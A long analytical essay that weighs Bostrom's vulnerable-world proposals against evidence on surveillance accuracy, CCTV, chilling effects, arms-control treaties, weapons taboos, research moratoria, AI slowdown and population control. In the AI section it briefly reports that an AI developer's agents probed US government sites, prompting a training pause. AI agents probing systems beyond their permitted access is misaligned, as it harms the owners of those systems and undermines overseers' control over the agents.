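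In general, let b be the share of people who are plotters, s the share of plotters whom the test detects and f the share of innocent people whom it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged person really is a plotter is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

The table assumes that the test detects every plotter (s = 1).

| Innocent people wrongly flagged (f) | Number worldwide | Innocent people per plotter | Chance that a flagged person is a plotter |
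|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.001% | 82,000 | 10 | 9% |

Bostrom thinks that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, there would be strong public support for imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. At that ratio, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.01 per cent, and 820,000 innocent people would be in prison. The ratio roughly matches another policy he mentions, detaining anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He also describes milder responses, such as keeping suspects away from the necessary equipment, or making only people on a list of concern wear tags.

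Continuous monitoring makes the problem harder because it repeats the test. If the software wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of people each day, and the errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 3.6 per cent of people at least once in a year, or nearly 300 million people worldwide. Keeping the yearly figure at 0.01 per cent would require a daily error rate of about one in 3.7 million. In practice, the software would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as chemistry teachers and farmers who handle fertiliser, so fewer people would come under suspicion but some of them would be questioned every week.

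Human review can greatly reduce false alarms. If officers correctly clear 99 per cent of the 8.2 million innocent people in the first example, 82,000 remain, or ten per plotter. But if they also mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the 8,200 plotters, 410 go free. To intercept 99.9 per cent of plotters, the software, the officers and the police together could miss only about eight. If officers cleared people more cautiously, they would catch more plotters but also leave more innocent people under suspicion.

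Facial recognition shows how accurate software can be at an easier task. London's Metropolitan Police reported in 2025 that its live cameras had scanned more than three million faces in a year and produced ten false alerts, a rate of about 0.0003 per cent, which is far below the rate that Bostrom's ratio requires. The figure excludes wanted people whom the cameras failed to recognise. The software only had to match faces against photographs on a watchlist, and officers could check a match by asking the person for identification. Detecting an intention is much harder, especially when the software has few or no past attacks of the same kind to learn from.

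### Crime and terrorism

Research on how surveillance affects crime has mainly studied closed-circuit television (CCTV). *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) pooled 76 evaluations that compared crime before and after cameras were installed, in areas with and without them. Crime fell by 13 per cent on average, according to Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. *CCTV Toolkit technical report* (Gaffney, Jolliffe and White, 2023) converts the same result to about 10 per cent. The fall was more than a third in car parks but only about 4 per cent for violent crime, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

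Cameras that somebody watched live were associated with less crime, while cameras that only recorded had no measurable effect. Live monitoring is of limited use, though, unless someone can respond. Gaffney and colleagues describe an earlier study of 13 English schemes in which control rooms often had no direct line to the police, so operators who saw a crime could only dial the emergency number, where their calls got no priority. An experiment in Newark, New Jersey, gave operators more help and their own patrol cars to send. Violent crime and disorder fell, but drug activity did not fall significantly.

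These results are useful but not very firm. Gaffney and colleagues gave the review a low rating on a standard quality checklist, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in the individual evaluations. The effects also varied greatly from place to place. Gaffney and colleagues report a low average economic return, partly because much of the cameras' benefit comes from preventing car theft, and each stolen car costs society relatively little. Bostrom suggests that the Panopticon could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and so pay for itself. The evidence on street cameras gives this claim little support, though it does not refute it, because street cameras cover far less of life than his tags would.

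In theory, CCTV works mostly by making offenders think the risk of arrest is too high. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Daniel Nagin's review of the research, concludes that a higher chance of arrest deters crime more reliably than a longer sentence does. This favours surveillance over harsher sentences for ordinary crime. The finding is much less relevant to an attacker who expects to die, so a fall in car theft is very weak evidence of how many members of the apocalyptic residual a camera would stop.

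Terrorism is a closer comparison. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, examined the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records by the National Security Agency (NSA). It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The records showed who had called whom but not what they said, so the finding does not rule out that more intrusive surveillance would work better.

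Some people have carried out attacks even though the authorities already had information about them. Salman Abedi, who killed 22 people at Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017, had once been a subject of interest to MI5, the British security service. According to David Anderson, who reviewed the case for the government, MI5 had about 20,000 closed cases like his. A search of its data had identified Abedi as one of a small number who deserved another look, but the meeting to discuss them was scheduled for 31 May, nine days after the attack.

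Public cases probably make surveillance look less effective than it is, because successful attacks become public while intelligence agencies keep secret some of the plots they stop. Still, the Panopticon would have to work almost without fail, and the known failures show how hard that would be.

### What people avoid when they feel watched

Surveillance also changes the behaviour of people who have done nothing wrong. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of punishment or exposure keeps someone from doing something lawful. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, about the agency's mass surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney examined whether people afterwards read fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects that might attract the government's attention.

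He found 48 articles that matched a list of terrorism-related keywords the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, received 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. To check that the subjects were sensitive, he asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most of the subjects were only moderately worrying.

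Average monthly views were about 19 per cent lower after the disclosures. A simple average could reflect a decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted an interrupted time series:

views in month t = a + bt + cA + dM + error.

Here A is 0 before the disclosures and 1 afterwards, and M is the number of months since the disclosures. c measures a sudden drop, and d measures a change in the trend. Penney found an immediate drop of over 30 per cent but no significant change in the trend. The article on Hamas had attracted huge numbers of readers during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that article excluded, the immediate drop was just under 25 per cent, and the trend changed from a rise of about 41,000 views a month to a fall of about 26,000.

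Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15 per cent that June. Subtracting this leaves about 10 percentage points that the disclosures might explain. Penney also compared the 30 most sensitive articles with articles on less worrying subjects. Views of the sensitive articles dropped by about 26 per cent, and views of articles on infrastructure by only 2 per cent. Views of articles on domestic security agencies dropped by 19 per cent in one version of the analysis and 7 per cent in another, and he considered neither drop a sign of a chilling effect. The contrast with the sensitive articles looks much weaker if the 19 per cent figure is used.

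The study later became evidence in a lawsuit that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had brought against the NSA in 2015 over its surveillance of internet traffic. In the *Salzberg Declaration*, the government's expert, Salzberg, called Penney's method "deeply flawed, inappropriate, and likely biased". In the *Second Salzberg Declaration* (2019), he objected that the comparison articles were unsuitable controls and that the data ended in July 2014, so it could not show an effect in later years. He added that nothing tied the drop to the particular surveillance programme at issue. Penney defended his work in the *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019) and argued that Salzberg's analysis was flawed. The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*.

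Salzberg's objection about the particular programme matters more to the lawsuit than to the general question, since readers may react to news of surveillance without knowing which programme collects what. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praised Penney's care but pointed out that he counted only desktop views of the articles he studied. His figures for Wikipedia as a whole covered all platforms, so readers' move to phones at the time could explain part of the difference in the long-run trends. It is less likely to explain a sharp drop in a single month.

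The evidence for a sudden drop is therefore fairly good, but the size of the drop is uncertain and the evidence that it lasted is weak. Other researchers found smaller or shorter effects. Penney reports that Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker measured a 5 per cent fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the disclosures. Sören Preibusch studied searches on Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that helps people stay anonymous, and found that changes in behaviour "faded quickly". People report a stronger reaction in surveys, although self-reports are weaker evidence than observed behaviour. In a 2017 survey cited by the Wikimedia Foundation, 78 per cent of American internet users said that government surveillance chilled their online speech.

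None of these researchers studied anything as intrusive as a camera worn around the neck. Bostrom acknowledges that people who believed everything was recorded might become guarded and conventional. This effect could be larger than anything measured on Wikipedia, though it could also fade as people got used to the tags. He also suggests that less crime could help people trust one another, though constant monitoring might weaken their own motives for obeying the law.

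Chilling effects can also make ordinary surveillance less useful to the police. People with something to hide have the strongest reason to switch to tools such as Tor, and if they do, the police learn less about them while still collecting data about everyone else. Such tools would not work against the Panopticon, because its cameras could see whatever people typed and read on their screens.

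## Treaties, inspections and taboos on dangerous technology

Even a flawless surveillance system would not stop a government from building a dangerous weapon for itself. Preventing that requires agreements among states, with ways to verify compliance and punish violations. Governments have tried this with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Norms against using these weapons developed alongside the treaties, so the record allows a rough comparison of control and values.

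### Counting the dangerous material

A technology is easiest to control when it depends on something scarce. Authorities can track the scarce input, inspect the places that hold it and punish anyone who diverts it. Nuclear weapons suit this method because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and raising that share to weapons grade takes a large industrial plant. Plutonium forms in reactors, and separating it from the spent fuel takes another kind of plant. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on fairly few sites.

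The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna does most of this work, and it keeps accounts much as a bank does. For each site it calculates

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

A plant's plutonium balance would be zero if nothing had been taken and every measurement were exact, but measurements always contain errors. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they will raise the alarm when about 130 kg seems to be missing. Someone would have to divert about 260 kg before the chance of an alarm reached 95 per cent. The IAEA assumes that 8 kg could be enough for a bomb, so 260 kg could be enough for more than 30. Inspectors reduce this problem by drawing up balances more often and by using cameras,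 seals and samples, but accounting alone cannot protect a large plant.

Restricting the ingredients of a weapon fails when those ingredients are common. Bostrom points out that in the "easy nukes" scenario, the authorities would have to remove glass, metal or batteries from the entire economy. Biological weapons are closer to that scenario than to real nuclear weapons, because a laboratory can grow a large stock of a pathogen from a tiny sample with equipment that is also used to make vaccines.

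### Why states break agreements

Two rival states may both be safer without a certain weapon and still both build it. If one builds it alone, the other is at its mercy, so each has a reason to build it whatever the other does. An agreement can change this calculation by making it costly to cheat. Let g be what a state expects to gain by cheating, d the chance that others detect it, and L the loss they would then impose. A state that cares only about these three things will comply when

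dL > g.

Inspectors can raise d, but L depends on what other governments are willing to do. A state that fears for its survival has a very large g, which the threat of trade sanctions may not outweigh.

Bostrom shows how rivalry could push even cautious people to risk catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler might not wait.

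Bostrom's solution is global governance. A world body could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect states as closely as necessary. It could also keep an arsenal in case somebody rebuilt one. Bostrom adds that a single superpower able to impose a rescue plan in an emergency would satisfy his hypothesis equally well. That would be much less attractive for everyone else, and a world authority that could not be removed would itself be a danger.

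He thinks the Cold War shows how hard it is to manage without such a body. Both superpowers knew they might be annihilated, and getting rid of most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet they achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort. He also doubts that a worse threat would bring agreement in time, since negotiations can take decades and a new vulnerability might leave much less time.

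States have cooperated on a smaller scale without a world authority. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed the same year as the missile agreement, governments phased out most of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that had not joined. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

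These agreements weaken the claim that only a world authority can make states cooperate. But industry had affordable substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, so g was low, and both superpowers kept plenty of other nuclear weapons. The missile treaty also ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a prohibited missile. Ordinary treaties can work for years, but not with the near-perfect reliability that Bostrom is looking for.

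### Stopping research and slowing it down

Giving up a technology before anyone develops it would avoid the need for inspections. Bostrom considers what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered an easy way to make a bomb. Szilard could have asked colleagues not to publish related work, but few would have listened without an explanation, and explaining would have spread the dangerous idea.

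A government ban would have faced similar problems. Officials would have had to close university physics departments without saying why, and the dismissed physicists would have had time to guess the reason. Someone might then have published the discovery to show off or to protest against the ban. Scientists abroad would in any case have made it independently. Bostrom concludes that secrecy can delay a dangerous technology but cannot be relied on to prevent it.

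Stopping all research would remove these clues, but Bostrom thinks a halt would itself be a catastrophe. Every country would also have to agree to stop, and any that secretly continued would gain an advantage over the rest.

Bostrom uses "differential technological development" to mean slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This can help even if people will eventually develop everything that is possible, because a vaccine is much more useful if it comes before the pathogen. He would discourage research on laser isotope separation, which could enrich uranium in smaller plants with less energy and so make illegal plants harder to find. He would also replace privately owned DNA synthesis machines with a few closely monitored companies that make DNA to order, which would create a scarce input where none exists now.

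It is hard to know early enough which technologies to slow down. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, argued in 1980 that people can easily redirect a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries depend on it. Commercial interests can also prevent a slowdown when the danger is fairly clear. In 2012 US regulators licensed a plant to enrich uranium with lasers, although the American Physical Society had asked them to require an assessment of proliferation risks as part of licensing. The company never built the plant, but work on the method continued. Slowing selected technologies is still much more realistic than general relinquishment, because most researchers can continue their work and a delay is useful even if some countries don't take part.

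### The nuclear treaties

Within a year of Hiroshima, a group of American advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal drew up the most ambitious plan to control a weapon. They concluded that inspectors could never keep up with rival national nuclear programmes, so they proposed an international authority that would itself own or manage uranium mines, enrichment plants and other dangerous facilities. Inspectors would not have to guess a government's intentions, because any such plant outside the authority's control would break the rules.

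Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding a rule that no state could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted all nuclear weapons destroyed first and insisted on keeping the veto. It abstained when the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American proposal at the end of the year. The plan then failed in the Security Council, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The failure fits well with the model of cheating. Whoever disarmed first had to trust the other side, and Stalin was unlikely to abandon his project while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb.

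The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allows five states to have nuclear weapons and commits them to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Only nine have it now, and almost every state has joined the treaty.

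It is hard to say how much of this the treaty achieved. Many countries never wanted a bomb, and others, such as West Germany and Japan, relied on American protection. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes. The treaty made such pressure easier to justify, and the inspections gave neighbours a reason to believe each other's promises, but both would have had less effect without a powerful state backing them.

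Iraq showed that the system could miss a nuclear weapons program, and North Korea showed that it could fail to stop one even after inspectors found evidence of it. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq declared, but learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been working on a bomb elsewhere. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. In North Korea, samples taken in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other states imposed sanctions, but an attack on North Korea could have led to a devastating war, and China did not want its government to collapse.

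### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositary governments, broke it from the start. Its weapons programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the official story didn't change until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from defectors. Some Soviet officials assumed that the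 Americans were cheating too, and the convention had no inspectors who could have shown them otherwise.

Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch cheats and could expose commercial secrets and work on defences. The first objection has some force, because a weapons laboratory differs little from a vaccine laboratory. But regular visits would have made it much riskier to run a programme as large as Biopreparat.

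Chemical weapons are easier to inspect because a military stockpile consists of tonnes of recognisable chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, and in 2023 its inspectors confirmed that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But members do not always declare everything. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces used sarin again in 2017.

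| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Plutonium, enriched uranium | None | Some key ingredients |
| Routine inspections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Serious violation by a member | Iraq, North Korea | Soviet Union | Syria |
| Confirmed large-scale use in war since 1945 | Only in August 1945 | None | Iraq, Syria |

Of the three weapons in the table, biological weapons are the only ones with no inspection system and the only ones without confirmed large-scale use in war since 1945. This doesn't mean that inspections are useless, because Iraq used gas in the 1980s, before the Chemical Weapons Convention existed, and germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield. But the table does show that preventing possession of a weapon is separate from preventing its use, since the Soviet Union broke a treaty against possessing biological weapons and never used the ones it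 made.

### Why governments did not use what they had

Richard Price, a political scientist, argued in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) that the special horror of gas is a product of history. High explosives can kill just as cruelly. In 1899 delegates at The Hague agreed not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gases. They gave up little, because no army had an effective one. Both sides used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, but afterwards governments still treated it as a separate kind of weapon that civilised countries should not use. They banned its use again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. In the Second World War the armies fighting in Europe held large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield.

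Price's account explains why people single out gas, but it is less convincing as a full explanation of why armies held back, because the taboo protected countries better if they could retaliate. In July 1944 Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to consider drenching German cities with gas and dismissed moral objections as absurd. They advised against it, largely because Germany would retaliate and the Allies would lose more than they gained. A few years earlier, Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, where it faced no such retaliation.

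Nina Tannenwald made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). Deterrence can explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union after both had large arsenals. It is a weaker explanation for why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, when the enemy had none, or in the Korean War, when the Soviet arsenal was still tiny. Tannenwald found officials in these wars who thought using the bomb would be morally wrong or would make their country an outcast. She also found leaders who resented the restriction. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. Their resentment suggests that the norm had some effect, but they were still considering using the bomb, so its use was not yet taboo in the strict sense that hardly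 anyone considers it.

Officials also had practical reasons for restraint. A 1966 study by scientists who advised the Pentagon found few good targets for tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam and warned that American troops would be more vulnerable if the other side obtained such weapons. An official who accepted this advice would have refused to use the bomb even without moral objections. Surveys can separate moral from practical motives better than historical documents can, because researchers can vary the military advantage of a nuclear attack while keeping everything else the same.

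### Testing the nuclear taboo

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on a hypothetical al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory, where both strikes would kill the same number of civilians. When the two were equally likely to destroy the target, only about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed, about half preferred the nuclear one. People who considered only the chances of success would have split evenly in the first case, so the public had some aversion to nuclear weapons. But a taboo should hold even when nuclear weapons are more useful, and for many respondents it did not.

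Opponents of the strike worried mainly about setting a precedent that could lead other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This worry is about consequences, but it still depends on a norm, since a precedent would do little harm if nobody expected countries to keep refraining from using nuclear weapons.

In August 1945, 85 per cent of Americans told pollsters they approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, and by 2015 only 46 per cent called it the right thing to do, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). The drop may not reflect a large change in values, because the pollsters had not asked people to choose between bombing civilians and losing American soldiers. The best-known experiment, Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), gave respondents that choice.

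*Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* describes a July 2015 survey in which a representative sample of Americans read a made-up news story. In the story, Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president must choose between marching on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, and bombing an Iranian city to try to shock the country into surrendering. Among respondents told that a nuclear weapon would kill 100,000 civilians, 56 per cent preferred the bombing to the invasion, compared with 67 per cent of those told that conventional bombs would kill the same number.

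The difference of 11 percentage points is the experiment's best measure of how much people minded the nuclear weapon itself. It is fairly small, which suggests that most respondents either accepted or rejected killing civilians whatever the weapon. Raising the death toll to 2 million reduced the share who preferred the nuclear strike to about 48 per cent. The widely quoted figure of 60 per cent is instead the share who would approve if the president had already ordered the strike. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives it as just over 59 per cent for both death tolls. People seem readier to support a president's decision to strike than to choose a strike themselves.

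Some respondents could also choose a diplomatic deal that would have left Iran's supreme leader in place without political power, much as Japan kept its emperor. According to War on the Rocks, 41.1 per cent accepted the deal and 40.3 per cent still preferred the nuclear strike. Respondents who supported the death penalty were more likely to support the bomb, and most of those who favoured the strike said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. A desire for retribution therefore probably explains some of the support, along with concern for soldiers.

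Critics doubt that answers to an invented story reveal much about real decisions. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such scenarios lack real political stakes, and they ran their own experiment before the 2016 presidential election, using Donald Trump's actual statements on nuclear weapons. Sagan and Valentino argue instead that a calm survey cannot recreate the anger and urgency of war, so it probably underestimates how many people would support using the bomb. Both points are reasonable, but fear of escalation would also be stronger in a real crisis, and the story included little about that risk.

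Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional-bombing part of the experiment in 2020 and argued that Americans take the protection of civilians more seriously than the original results suggest. Support for the bombing depended partly on whether the survey had prompted people to think about law and ethics. A president's lawyers and generals would also raise these subjects, but the president can ignore them.

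Later experiments suggest that the results are not unique to one country. Dill, Sagan and Valentino (2022), in *Kettles of hawks*, extended the research to Britain, France and Israel and found that Americans were not unusually hawkish. Schwartz (2024) examines how the public reacts when another country uses nuclear weapons. In 1950 NSC-68, an influential American policy paper, had predicted that people abroad, especially in Western Europe, would doubt the justice of a nuclear war more than Americans would. But in survey experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, support for a nuclear attack ranged from 37 to 54 per cent and was no lower when an ally or partner carried it out than when the respondents' own government did. None of the targets in these scenarios had nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence of how people would view an attack that could bring retaliation.

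The largest recent replication, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026), varied the number of soldiers at risk. It surveyed 2,957 American adults online in autumn 2024, using versions of the Iran story. In most versions, between 100 and 40,000 American soldiers would die if the ground war continued, while a nuclear strike would prevent further American losses but kill either 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. Support for the strike grew with the expected American losses, and there was significant support for killing 2 million civilians even when only 100 soldiers were expected to die. Support was lower when the story mentioned political opposition to the war instead of American deaths.

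Two further results suggest that people weren't weighing lives against each other at a fixed ratio. A strike that saved 8,000 soldiers was more popular if it reduced losses from 8,000 to zero than from 20,000 to 12,000. The researchers also offered everyone the two nuclear strikes side by side, expecting the smaller one to look better next to the larger. They report that people appalled by thousands of civilian deaths may accept them as a "lesser evil" when the alternative kills millions. The participants were paid volunteers, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so the exact percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole country. The comparisons between versions are more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to versions at random.

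These experiments are strong evidence that public opinion would not reliably stop a president who wanted to use the bomb in a costly war, but much weaker evidence about whether a president would want to. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a reply in *International Organization*, calls the survey literature theoretically problematic and argues that its flaws make past and future restraint harder to understand. Reid Pauly, a political scientist, found in 2018 that American officials and experts who took part in Cold War crisis games were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. People responsible for such decisions may know more about the consequences, or may have absorbed a professional norm that the public doesn't share.

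### How much deterrence explains

Deterrence is enough to explain, without a taboo, why nuclear powers have not attacked each other with nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that many strategists think the superpowers' relationship became more stable in the mid-1960s, when each could be fairly sure of retaliating after an attack. Submarines were especially useful because an enemy could not expect to find them all. Before the mid-1960s, American war plans had leaned much more towards striking first in a crisis, but leaders became more careful once an attack meant losing their own cities.

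Fear of nuclear retaliation explains less about wars against countries without the bomb. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, nor did the Soviet Union use them in Afghanistan, although neither enemy had any to retaliate with. Some enemies without the bomb had nuclear-armed friends, and conventional weapons were often good enough. Governments also feared encouraging other countries to build or use the bomb. Together, these reasons could explain most of the record of non-use without any moral aversion. But they became stronger because other governments regarded nuclear use as outrageous, so the moral norm and the strategic calculation were not entirely separate.

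The balance could change as weapons change. A small and very accurate nuclear weapon will seem more acceptable to leaders who hold back because nuclear weapons kill civilians indiscriminately, but not to leaders who object to any nuclear explosion. Deterrence could fail in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, where submarines are easy to track. A norm could still restrain governments then, but the surveys suggest it may not restrain them much if leaders believe they will lose the war by waiting.

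### When scientists restrain themselves

Scientists have sometimes agreed to limit their own work before any government made them. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the resulting microbes would be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could continue in laboratories with safeguards matched to the risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into guidelines for the researchers it funded.

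Scientists widely observed the moratorium, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, many depended on the same funder, and the complete pause lasted only months. The risks later turned out to be lower than feared, so scientists never faced a long conflict between safety and a valuable discovery. The moratorium also had no effect on secret military research. Soviet biologists attended the conference while their government was starting a programme to use the new genetics in weapons.

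In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do this before the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. Some foreign scientists knew of his plans but didn't report him. After the announcement, scientists around the world condemned him and his university dismissed him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos.

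The norm did not stop one scientist, but it made him an outcast instead of a pioneer and probably discouraged others. It also gave the Chinese authorities a reason to punish him. An occasional violation would be acceptable for a practice that harms a few people each time, but not for one that could cause a pandemic. Companies are now challenging the norm again. In 2025, new American companies raised money to develop embryo editing for reproduction, while three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on it.

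The campaign against mirror life began at a much earlier stage of the technology's development. Many biological molecules exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and natural predators might be unable to control it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants. They urged researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for attempts. One of the scientists, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

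Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would probably take at least a decade. Few people would lose much if mirror organisms were banned, and making one would take many difficult steps that others could notice. These are better conditions for restraint than Asilomar's organisers had. The dispute is over where research should stop, because mirror-image molecules could make useful drugs that the body breaks down slowly. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China builds such molecules, has argued against halting this research. Banning only the last steps towards a mirror bacterium would allow more useful work, but it would also leave fewer steps for anyone who decided to ignore the ban.

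### Slowing down AI

Artificial intelligence is a harder case because its developers expect to gain a great deal from it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They want governments to build it now and eventually use it for an international halt, which might last decades. Controls would focus on specialised computer chips, much as nuclear controls focus on enriched uranium, because training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of them. Barnett and Scher concede that the plan would be difficult to implement and would delay AI's benefits. They also warn that training may not always need so many chips, which would make development harder to detect and stop.

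Until governments agree on something of this kind, restraint depends on competing companies. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned the same month and warned that AI could kill everyone, NDTV reported.

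The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September 2026 after its agents probed US government sites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards. The pause didn't bind other companies, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had suggested days earlier that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. On 29 September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

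## Population control compared with voluntary fertility decline

Governments have tried both central control and cultural change to slow population growth, and far more widely than they have tried them on any weapon. Some forced parents to have fewer children, while others offered contraception and let parents decide. Birth rates fell under both approaches, so researchers can ask how much coercion added to the decline.

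Population stood beside technology in the arguments of the 1970s because many writers expected it to multiply every other danger. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren expressed the idea in a formula:

environmental impact = population × consumption per person × damage per unit of consumption.

If population doubles and the other terms stay the same, the damage doubles too. More people would also need more food, fuel and land, which could cause famine and war. The SRI group devoted two of its six sectors to population, and Heilbroner and Ophuls listed population growth among the pressures that could lead to authoritarian government.

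The formula doesn't show that population is the most important term. China's population grew by less than half between 1979 and 2023, while its carbon dioxide emissions per person grew more than fivefold.

### Hardin's case for coercion

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument for compulsory population limits in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). He reasoned that a finite world can support only a finite population, so growth must eventually stop. He then asked whether people would stop it voluntarily.

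His model was a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit but shares the damage from overgrazing with the other herders. Suppose 100 herders share the pasture, and an extra cow brings its owner 1 unit of profit but does 5 units of damage. The owner's share of the damage is only 0.05, so he gains 0.95 while the group as a whole loses 4. Every herder has the same incentive, so they keep adding cattle until they ruin the pasture.

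Hardin thought parents were in the same position. If each family had to live on its own resources, those who had too many children could not feed them. In a welfare state other people share the cost, so parents have more children than the society can support.

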